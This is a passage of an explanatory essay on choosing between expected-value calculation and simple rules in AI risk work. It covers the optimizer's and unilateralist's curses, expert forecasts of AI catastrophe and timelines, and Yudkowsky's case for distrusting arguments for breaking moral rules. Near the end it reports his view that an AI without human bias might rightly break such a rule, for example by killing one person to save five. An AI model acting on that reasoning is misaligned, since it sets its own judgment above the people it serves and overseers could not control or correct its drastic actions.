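# Expected-value maximisation or bounded heuristics: how to decide under uncertainty in AI risk work

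## What does it mean to decide by expected value, and what is the alternative?

People who try to lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence will mostly never be able to measure the effects of their decisions. A funder chooses between research grants, a researcher decides whether to publish a finding, and a company's managers decide whether to keep training a model that has behaved alarmingly. The worst outcome they fear is human extinction. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. An action meant to reduce the risk can also backfire and increase it.

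One way to choose is to estimate the consequences of every available action and take the action with the best estimate. The alternative is to follow simple rules that forbid some actions, however good their estimated consequences. Most people do some of each in practice, so the disagreement is mainly about which to follow when the estimate and the rule conflict.

The quantity that people estimate under the first approach is expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action *a* with *n* possible outcomes,

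$$EV(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(a)\,v_i$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *i*, and $v_i$ is how good that outcome is. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £50 has an expected value of £5.

Expected utility is calculated in the same way, but with utilities in place of amounts such as pounds. Briggs (2014) explains in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* that the utility of an outcome measures how far a person prefers it, or should prefer it, to the alternatives. For example, someone might be offered either £1 million for certain or a coin toss that pays £2.2 million on heads and nothing on tails. The toss has the higher expected value, £1.1 million, but taking the certain million is sensible because the second million improves a life less than the first. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, £1 million a utility of 1, and £2.2 million a utility of 1.4, the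 toss has an expected utility of only 0.7.

That difference mostly disappears with extinction. Suppose a person counts just two outcomes, survival with a utility of 1 and extinction with a utility of 0. The expected utility of any action is then the probability of survival, and a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth the same as a certain cut of 0.01 points. The caution that makes people refuse the coin toss gives them no reason to prefer the certain cut, which is why expected-value reasoning about extinction so readily favours long shots.

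### The standard and the procedure

Expected-value reasoning often goes together with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* also covers broader versions, which judge an act by the consequences of the motive behind it or of a general rule about acts of that kind. Versions also differ on whether the consequences that count are those that actually follow or those that one could expect, and Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* treats these as two different theories. A donor who funds a promising project that turns out badly acted wrongly on the actual-consequence theory but may have acted rightly on the expected-value one.

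A consequentialist can separate the standard of rightness, which states what makes an action right, from the decision procedure, which is the method a person uses to choose. Accepting consequentialism therefore doesn't commit someone to calculating consequences before acting. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest and most obvious form of the view as one that uses a single formula both as the criterion of right and wrong and as the method for everyday decisions. Cekić, in *Utilitarizam*, traces the separation to the philosopher Eugene Bales, and suspects that it spread because it helped utilitarians answer the complaint that their theory demands too much of people.

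A consequentialist can judge actions by their results and still recommend against calculating expected value, because whether calculating leads to good results is itself a question about consequences. Calculation takes time, the facts are often missing, and people tend to estimate large benefits for things they already want to do. Others also need to be able to predict what someone will do before they can trust that person. If following rules leads to better outcomes than calculating afresh each time, the consequentialist standard favours following rules.

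A common illustration is an investor who judges investments by their total return but does best by buying an index fund, since attempts to pick winners so often fail. The economist John Quiggin disliked this example. In *Word for Wednesday*, Quiggin (2003) borrowed the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's insult that the claim "isn't even wrong", and doubted that early utilitarians such as Bentham would have advocated a criterion that nobody could use. He has a point about the example, because total return is known only afterwards. The contrast is therefore partly between actual and expected results, and an investor who judges by expected return and allows for risk may find that the index fund meets that standard too. A narrower claim still holds, and it is the one that matters for AI risk. Even a person who wants to maximise expected value should not always act on her own estimate of it, because her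 estimate can differ from the true figure.

Peter Railton gave this position its best-known form in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He was replying to critics who thought that constant attention to the greater good would estrange people from their friends and their own projects. Railton proposed the sophisticated consequentialist, whom the textbook chapter *The Alienation Objection* describes as committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life without being especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. Such a person can help a friend out of plain affection. He remains a consequentialist because he would change his habits if he came to believe they made things worse overall.

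In R. M. Hare's two-level view, people follow "intuitive" principles, such as not stealing, in daily life and turn to "critical" thinking, which weighs consequences directly, only when they need to. Hare imagined an archangel who would use only critical thinking and a "prole" who would use none, with real people somewhere in between. He thought people should turn to critical thinking when two principles conflict or, as McDonough (1992) adds in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, when they have no rule for the case. According to the encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare also thought they should do so when a case is so unusual that they have to ask whether the ordinary principles fit it.

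That last trigger creates a problem for AI risk work. A technology that might end the human species is about as unusual as a case can get, so a reader of Hare could conclude that people working on AI risk should drop the rules and calculate, even though this is where they have the least evidence to calculate with. McDonough's objection adds to the difficulty, since he thinks principles conflict far more often than Hare supposed, so people would be calculating much of the time anyway. The two-level view shows that a consequentialist may follow rules, but it does not settle whether she should do so when the stakes are enormous and the situation is new.

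Hooker objects to separating the standard of right action from the procedure for deciding. Suppose an official keeps a rule against lying on the one occasion when a lie would have prevented a disaster. If rules belong only to the procedure, she did the wrong thing by following the right method, which is an odd thing to tell someone who asked for guidance. Rule-consequentialism, the theory Hooker favours, avoids this by making the rules part of the standard, so that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. For most practical purposes, the two camps would give the official the same advice beforehand and differ only in how they judged her act afterwards.

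### Bounded heuristics, and a choice between two grants

A bounded heuristic is a simple rule that limits which actions are open and does not require estimating all their consequences. One such rule in AI risk work is never to deceive the public. A researcher who follows it does not run an exaggerated demonstration, even if she believes it would frighten politicians into passing a good law, so she does not need to predict their reaction. Another rule is to do nothing drastic alone. This prevents one group from deciding by itself to carry out, for example, a pivotal act, which is a single action large enough to move humanity off a path to AI catastrophe. A rule for companies is to stop when a preset danger threshold is crossed. Before training a model, the managers write down which test result would make them halt, and if they get that result, they halt without debating again whether it is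 wise.

These rules still require estimation. Someone has to choose the danger threshold by thinking about consequences, though earlier and with less pressure to reach a convenient answer. A rule against deception doesn't help a funder choose between two honest projects. The rules can also conflict. If the most careful company in a race halts at its threshold and a reckless rival takes the lead, the careful company's managers may wonder whether halting was itself a drastic unilateral step. People who aren't consequentialists can adopt these rules too, since many refuse to deceive the public simply because they think deception is wrong.

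Suppose a funder has money for only one of two grants. Grant A has a 1% chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point and otherwise does nothing, so its expected cut is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 percentage points. Grant B is certain to cut the risk by 0.005 percentage points. A funder who maximises expected value picks Grant A, because its expected cut is twice as large.

Then a colleague notices that Grant A might backfire. Perhaps the research would also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. She puts the chance at 2% and the damage at one percentage point, and the sum becomes

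$$0.01\times 1-0.02\times 1=-0.01$$

Grant A, which looked twice as good as Grant B, now raises the risk by 0.01 points on average. It falls behind Grant B once the chance of backfire passes just 0.5%, and does net harm once that chance passes 1%. Nobody has data that could distinguish a 0.3% chance of a research programme backfiring from a 2% chance, so the ranking depends on a number the funder cannot check.

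A defender of expected value will reply, correctly, that the arithmetic gave the wrong answer only because a term was missing, and gave the right one when the colleague supplied it. In practice, though, no one had flagged the term as missing. Suppose instead that the funder had followed a rule of funding nothing that could plausibly make things worse until an outsider had looked for the ways it might. With no outsider available, she would have chosen Grant B. If Grant A really had no downside, following the rule would have left her 0.005 points worse off. If it had the downside that the colleague found, the rule would have left her 0.015 points better off. On those figures, the rule does better on average whenever the chance of such an overlooked downside is above one in four. This is itself an expected-value calculation, but it is about the rule, and it depends on how often projects like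 this one have a hidden downside. A funder might find some past cases to help estimate that.

### Why AI risk strains the method

Briggs groups the arguments for maximising expected utility into two types. One type is statistical. Over a long run of similar gambles, the average result tends towards the expected value, so a person who maximises it will probably come out ahead. Insurers and casinos rely on this, but extinction can happen only once, so there is no long run to average over. A funder makes many small grants, but she never observes whether any of them moved the risk by 0.01 points, so she cannot correct her estimates the way an insurer corrects its premiums.

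The other type rests on representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for instance, if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z) behaves as though she were maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. This holds for one-off gambles too. But the conditions ensure only consistency, so a person with wildly mistaken probabilities can satisfy all of them, and in the grant example all the harm came from the mistaken probability.

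There may be no single right probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities as one of four challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, and aversion to risk. If we can say only that Grant A's chance of backfiring is between zero and 2%, its expected effect ranges from a cut of 0.01 points to an increase of 0.01, and the formula alone cannot rank it against Grant B.

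Current forecasts show how wide such ranges get. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records) how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives answers that assume either slow progress, with AI remaining a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives medians without either assumption.

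| Median forecaster | Progress assumed | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert | No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | Insider.gr |
| Superforecaster | No assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | Insider.gr |

Medians don't show the most extreme estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave 60 to 80% for extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050, in a Swedish newspaper's poll that Omni summarised in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others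 in the poll thought the risk was low, and some said too little is known to give any figure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to giving such probabilities at all because scientific claims must be open to disproof, as she told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

These differences affect how much a grant could reduce risk. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe far short of extinction at 0.88% by 2050. Someone who accepts that figure must think extinction risk over that period is no higher, so they cannot believe any grant will cut it by a full percentage point, though a grant could still raise it by that much.

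Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' date was 2047. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

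The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the group calculated that the milestone would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the pace in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster there, gave a 60% probability of reaching it by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the August figures assume that only technical limits slow the work. These dates are earlier than the panel's 2050 partly because writing software is a much narrower achievement than outdoing professionals in every office job.

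One setting in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, for whether progress on longer tasks keeps accelerating, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The forecasters have since added two other methods, which gave similar dates to the first. They find this mildly encouraging but concede that their existing views may have biased their choice of inputs.

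More discussion does not reliably narrow the gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought sceptics and worried forecasters together to find out what would change their minds. Neither side moved much, and they stood roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best test questions that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow that difference by about one point, so anyone who must decide before then will have to do so while the dispute is unresolved.

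Other people's reactions make the probabilities even harder to estimate. A company estimating what a pause in its own research would achieve has to guess whether its rivals would pause too, while they make the same guess about the company. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US Treasury objected to slowing down, saying "We can't pause", because China would not. Panel members also disagreed about whether governments would respond to smaller disasters by imposing protections before a very large one occurred. Effects that depend on other people's reactions, such as lost trust, imitation or racing, are called second-order effects, and the colleague's worry about Grant A concerned one of them. Announcing a rule in advance also has second-order effects, because a rival who knows that a company will halt at a given test result can plan to halt too or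 to use the time to get ahead.

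## Why do plans chosen by estimated value turn out worse than estimated?

The colleague who examined Grant A found a term that the funder had left out. Suppose instead that a funder leaves nothing out, has no stake in the answer, and makes estimates that are right on average. If she compares ten projects and funds the one with the highest estimate, it will usually turn out worse than she estimated. If ten equally careful funders can each start the same harmful project alone, one of them probably will. Both problems occur without self-serving reasoning, though it can make them worse.

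### Why the highest estimate is too high

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, an effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A project reaches the top of a list partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high. A funder who picks from the top therefore tends to pick overestimated projects, even if the errors across the whole list average zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the same effect to explain why supermarket queues move more slowly than expected.

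The proof is short. Let option $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and estimate $V_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. Call the truly best option $b$ and the option with the highest estimate $c$. Then

$$E[V_c]\ \ge\ E[V_b]\ =\ \mu_b\ \ge\ E[\mu_c]$$

$E[V_c]$ is at least $E[V_b]$ because the chosen project has the highest estimate. $E[V_b]$ equals $\mu_b$ because the errors average zero, and $\mu_b$ is at least $E[\mu_c]$ because no project is worth more than the best one. So the funder should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, unless one project is so far ahead that errors can't change which one ranks first.

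How far the chosen plan falls short of its estimate depends on the number of options and the size of the errors. Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, reproduced in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed (bell-curve) error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it would average about 2.04.

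The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, but it weakens less than the 2006 article reported. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the article's simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the original 0.22. When they are two standard deviations apart, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.21.

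If the true values of ten projects also follow a standard normal distribution, and each estimate has a standard normal error as before, then each estimate is the sum of two independent quantities, each with a variance of 1. Its standard deviation is therefore √2. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the largest of the ten estimates averages √2 × 1.54, or about 2.18. True value and error contribute equally to the variance of the estimates, so on average each makes up half of the largest estimate. The chosen project is therefore worth about 1.09 on average, half of what the funder expected.

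She still did well by estimating, because a project picked at random would be worth zero on average, and even someone who knew all the true values would get only 1.54.

### What the correction needs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The funder starts from a prior, which is her view of how projects of this kind usually turn out, and pulls each estimate towards it. If true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the error in estimate $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the corrected estimate (for normal distributions) is

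$$\hat{\mu}_i = m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(V_i-m)$$

In the ten-project case, $m$ is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, so the fraction is one half. The top estimate falls from 2.18 to 1.09, which is what the project is worth on average, so the expected disappointment is zero.

When all the estimates are equally reliable, the formula shrinks them all by the same fraction, which doesn't change their order. The project with the highest raw estimate is still the best choice, so the curse alone is no reason for the funder to stop picking it. She does need the correction when she compares that project's value with its cost, or with the known value of a safe alternative.

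Shrinking estimates towards the prior can change their ranking when some are less reliable than others. Suppose a speculative project has an estimate of 3 with an error of 3, and a familiar one has an estimate of 1 with an error of 0.5. With the same prior as before, the speculative project's estimate shrinks to 3 × 1/10 = 0.3 and the familiar one's to 1 × 1/1.25 = 0.8. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, cited a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this point. When reliability varies enough, people who rely on raw estimates will predictably choose the wrong option as well as overrate it.

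All of this requires knowing $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains, the Bayesian correction removes the whole bias only if the assumed prior matches the true one, and assuming the wrong error size causes similar problems. The table below shows what happens to a funder with ten projects who assumes her errors have a standard deviation of 1, and so halves every estimate, when the true standard deviation is different.

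| Real size of her errors | Average top estimate | After halving | Average true value of the chosen project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 4.87 | 2.43 | 0.49 |

If her errors are larger than she thinks, halving the estimate helps but still leaves it far too high. If her errors are only 0.5, halving makes the estimate less accurate, since it goes from 0.34 too high to 0.52 too low.

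A funder of AI risk research never sees what her grants achieved, so she can't learn how large her errors are the way an oil company can, by comparing old estimates with what the wells produced.

Hierarchical Bayesian analysis would get the prior, roughly, from her estimates themselves, by treating the options as a sample from a larger population. Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a 2007 paper on decision trees. A co-author of the 2007 paper judges Smith and Winkler's the better one in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). But the spread of the estimates shows only the combined effect of real differences and errors. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.41, the projects' real values and the errors could each have a standard deviation of 1, and she should then halve each estimate. The real values could equally have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors 1.4, and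 she should then cut each estimate by 98%. To tell which is true, she needs separate evidence about her errors, such as repeated independent estimates of the same project, and even those won't reveal a mistake that all the estimators share.

### When anyone can act alone

Selection also favours optimistic errors when many people judge one project and any one of them can go ahead with it. In 1859 many people in Australia could have released European rabbits. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm and had a dozen or two shipped from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

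Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the rabbits as an example of what they call the unilateralist's curse: the tendency of a harmful action to be taken when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. In their model, $N$ actors each estimate the true value $V$ of an action, with independent errors, and each acts if her own estimate is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors and $V$ is negative, the chance $p$ that a given actor goes ahead and the chance $P$ that at least one does are

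$$p=1-F(-V),\qquad P=1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose an action is truly worth −1 and each actor's estimate of its value has an independent, standard normal error. An actor goes ahead only if her error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. With ten actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%. It is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty. Nobody is selfish or biased, and the average of the ten estimates would nearly always give the right answer, but the action goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive.

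The optimist still acts after shrinking her own estimate, because with a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.4, which is still positive. She has overlooked that her decision matters only if everyone else has declined, which is evidence that she is wrong. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem. Whoever values an item most highly has probably overvalued it, so sensible bidders bid less than their own estimate.

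Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for when the true value and the errors are both standard normal. With two actors, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But the actors need to know how many of them there are, how reliable their estimates are, and that the others are using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such calculations may often be infeasible.

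### Deferring to the group, and what it costs

Their simpler remedies are to share information, to let one person or institution decide for everyone, or to vote. An actor who defers can still believe that the group is wrong, so long as she doesn't act on that belief. The table applies these remedies to ten actors.

| Rule | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 82% | nearly 100% |
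| One of the ten decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| At least six of ten must vote for it | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten pool their estimates and use the average | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Microbiologists in the United States similarly agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

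Other cases are harder. A researcher who has found a dangerous technique can't consult everyone about publishing it without revealing it. People who have shared all their facts may still disagree. Deferring to national law moves the problem to governments, and the most optimistic one then decides for the world. It also isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't act only because they thought the action was a bad idea and never developed the ability, so a vote among those who can act leans towards acting. A vote among AI companies on whether to build a more powerful system would be biased in this way, because it would leave out everyone who refused to start such a company.

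The curse also works in reverse. When any one actor can block something good, whether it happens depends on the most pessimistic estimate. A company that halts a project whenever a single reviewer objects will halt some projects it should have continued. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, concludes that an actor with a veto should raise her estimate of the project's value before deciding whether to block it.

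In the table, deferring to a majority loses almost no value, but only because the ten actors' errors are independent. Suppose an action is actually worth +1, but all ten actors share a prejudice that lowers each estimate by 2. They then judge it as they would normally judge an action worth −1. A majority approves it 0.2% of the time, whereas if each could act alone, at least one would take it 82% of the time. The model is therefore as strong an argument against voting when most people share a mistake as it is for voting when their errors are independent.

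Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov as further examples. It also argues that many pressures, such as loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

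Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they look. Tubman and Schindler defied people who were not trying to serve the common good, so the model doesn't cover them. A reader commenting on the post made a similar objection about Ellsberg's colleagues. Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, which a rule against drastic action would hardly have forbidden. People may also be more likely to remember lone actors who were right than those who were wrong. Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands when the profession thought it pointless, better supports the objection.

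Armstrong thinks institutions already handle many cases of the curse. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI is all three. That seems the right place to draw the line. The benefit of tolerating mavericks comes from many attempts, most of which fail without doing much harm, so it doesn't justify an attempt that could end in extinction.

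### How far off have forecasts about AI been?

The size of the errors matters for both corrections, and so does whether people share them. Some forecasts about AI have now come due.

In November and December 2025, the expert panel introduced earlier forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

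The forecasting error is smaller than it sounds. The problem set changes over time, so later scores may be lower. A reader commenting on the post also noted that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, three different ones in total. The experts' median forecast was therefore equivalent to about two problems, about three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

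A forecast from spring 2026 had a similar outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task an AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR, which runs the test, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

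The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned AI, including when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts had given the four results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

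Not every group has underrated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of these people were recruited through a newsletter and social media, and half expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one programming benchmark (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). They did worse outside the benchmarks, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion. The survey included an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling a current one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

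So the errors have often been large, and forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. The two models assume unbiased estimators, which wouldn't err mostly in one direction. If a funder's advisers all think AI is moving more slowly than it is, she will overrate every project that needs fifteen years to pay off. Shrinking all her estimates by the same fraction won't move quicker projects above those in her ranking.

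Pooling forecasts reduces the errors that people don't share. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

A grant decision also involves the harder task of forecasting what would happen if someone took a given action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that nobody has shown they do as well on these conditional ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about the action's effect. For example, companies might pause AI development mainly when something has already gone wrong, in which case disasters would be more common after pauses even if pausing prevented some of them. Alexander adds that the usual forecasting techniques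 seem to fail for AI progress, though some experts dispute this.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their views about long-run risk. This is weak evidence because only 38 questions had resolved, but it gives a funder no basis for using short-term accuracy to choose between an adviser who puts extinction risk at 1% and one who puts it at 20%.

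### Can expected value absorb the corrections?

A defender of expected value will say that both curses come from misapplying the method. Someone who expects 2.18 from a project worth 1.09 has miscalculated the expected value, because she ignored what she knew about her own errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents the Bayesian correction as the solution. Likewise, an actor who ignores the silence of nine others has left out evidence.

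This is right in theory, and it matters in practice wherever someone has a record of past errors. It helps less with Grant A, which had an estimated cut in extinction risk of 0.01 percentage points, against a certain 0.005 for Grant B. Suppose projects like Grant A do nothing on average, so the prior mean is zero. Grant A then keeps its lead only if the correction removes less than half of its estimate. That requires the error to be smaller than the real spread among such projects, and the funder can't tell whether it is. If the error is half the spread, Grant A's corrected figure is 0.008 points and it is still clearly better. If the error is three times the spread, the figure is 0.001 and Grant B is five times better.

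She could put probabilities on the possible error sizes too and average over them. The answer would depend on the probabilities she chose, and it would still leave out any consequence nobody had thought of.

The defender can fall back on the weaker claim that the funder knows she should discount shaky estimates more than solid ones, even if she doesn't know by how much. She can try a range of error sizes to see whether the winner changes. If the same project wins throughout, she can reasonably fund it. For Grant A and Grant B the winner does change, so a funder who takes the certain cut is following a rule of caution, because her calculation no longer identifies a winner.

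A rule such as voting has a clearer advantage over calculation when any one of several people could take the action. On the figures above, a vote among them does nearly as well as pooling everyone's estimates, and it doesn't require the prior, error size and count of other actors that the calculated correction needs. Voting relies on people making different mistakes, so a researcher deciding whether to publish a dangerous result should ask people who trained elsewhere and don't rely on the same forecasts as she does.

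## Should people distrust their own arguments for breaking moral rules?

A researcher deciding whether to publish a dangerous result can ask others, whose mistakes may differ from hers. Someone who has persuaded himself to steal or seize power for a good cause seldom asks anyone, and he often stands to gain from doing so, so his mistakes are likely to favour that conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn that AI could cause human extinction, argued in 2008 that people should distrust such conclusions even when they can find no fault in the reasoning.

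### Why a convincing case for a harmful act is suspect

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky suggests that revolutionaries tend to start out believing they are morally better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and then become corrupt themselves, even if they never planned to. He argues that this pattern may have evolved, because ancestors who began sincerely and then became corrupt left more descendants thanks to the power they gained. People would then have inherited a tendency to find unselfish reasons for acts that end up serving themselves.

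If so, a man's feeling that everyone would be better off with him in charge is weak evidence that they would be, since his brain would probably produce the feeling either way. He can't correct for this by looking inward, because a biased conclusion feels like a plain fact about the world. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware", meaning the brain.

His remedy is to work out which acts the bias recommends and forbid them. One rule is not to cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He avoids the milder wording "even when it seems it would" because people who are convinced of their case will answer that it doesn't merely seem that way.

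The rule depends on the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that overestimate how much their self-interested acts hurt others. They would need the opposite rule, which is to help themselves even when it seems to harm the group. He therefore regards the human rule as consequentialism applied to habits of reasoning instead of single acts.

Philosophers often test such rules with a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes one innocent person in front of it. In the example, the push is certain to work and nothing else will. Yudkowsky replies that no human can know both of these things, though an AI without the human bias might, and that the push could be right for such an AI. He admits that this feels like a dodge, since people do sometimes have to choose between lives.

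Several readers objected in 2008 that Yudkowsky had told a plausible story about tribes without showing that it was true. One doubted that power changes people at all, since the same favours for friends that seem kind in a builder are called corrupt in a politician. Another thought Yudkowsky had overemphasised human failings and underestimated how hard it is for anyone, human or machine, to predict distant consequences. These are fair criticisms of his explanation, and the last one also weakens his exemption for AI. His advice to humans can still be right, because it depends mainly on how often people wrongly conclude that they should break a moral rule, whatever the cause.

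### How many apparent exceptions are real?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the error rate matters so much. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose people consider breaking a serious moral rule on 10,000 occasions, and doing so would really be for the best on 100 of them. They recognise 90 of those 100. On the other 9,900 occasions they wrongly conclude that breaking the rule is for the best 10% of the time, which makes 990 mistakes. If $J$ means that breaking the rule is justified and $A$ that it appears to be, then

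$$P(J\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid J)\,P(J)}{P(A\mid J)\,P(J)+P(A\mid \text{not }J)\,P(\text{not }J)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.99}\approx 0.083$$

A good argument for breaking the rule raises the chance that the act is justified from 1% to about 8%. But eleven out of twelve people who have such an argument are mistaken, even though they are right about 90% of the time in general.

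The next table keeps the 90% fixed and varies the other two numbers. The last two columns give the percentage of apparent exceptions that are real.

| How often an unjustified case looks justified | If 1% of cases are justified | If 10% of cases are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 91% |
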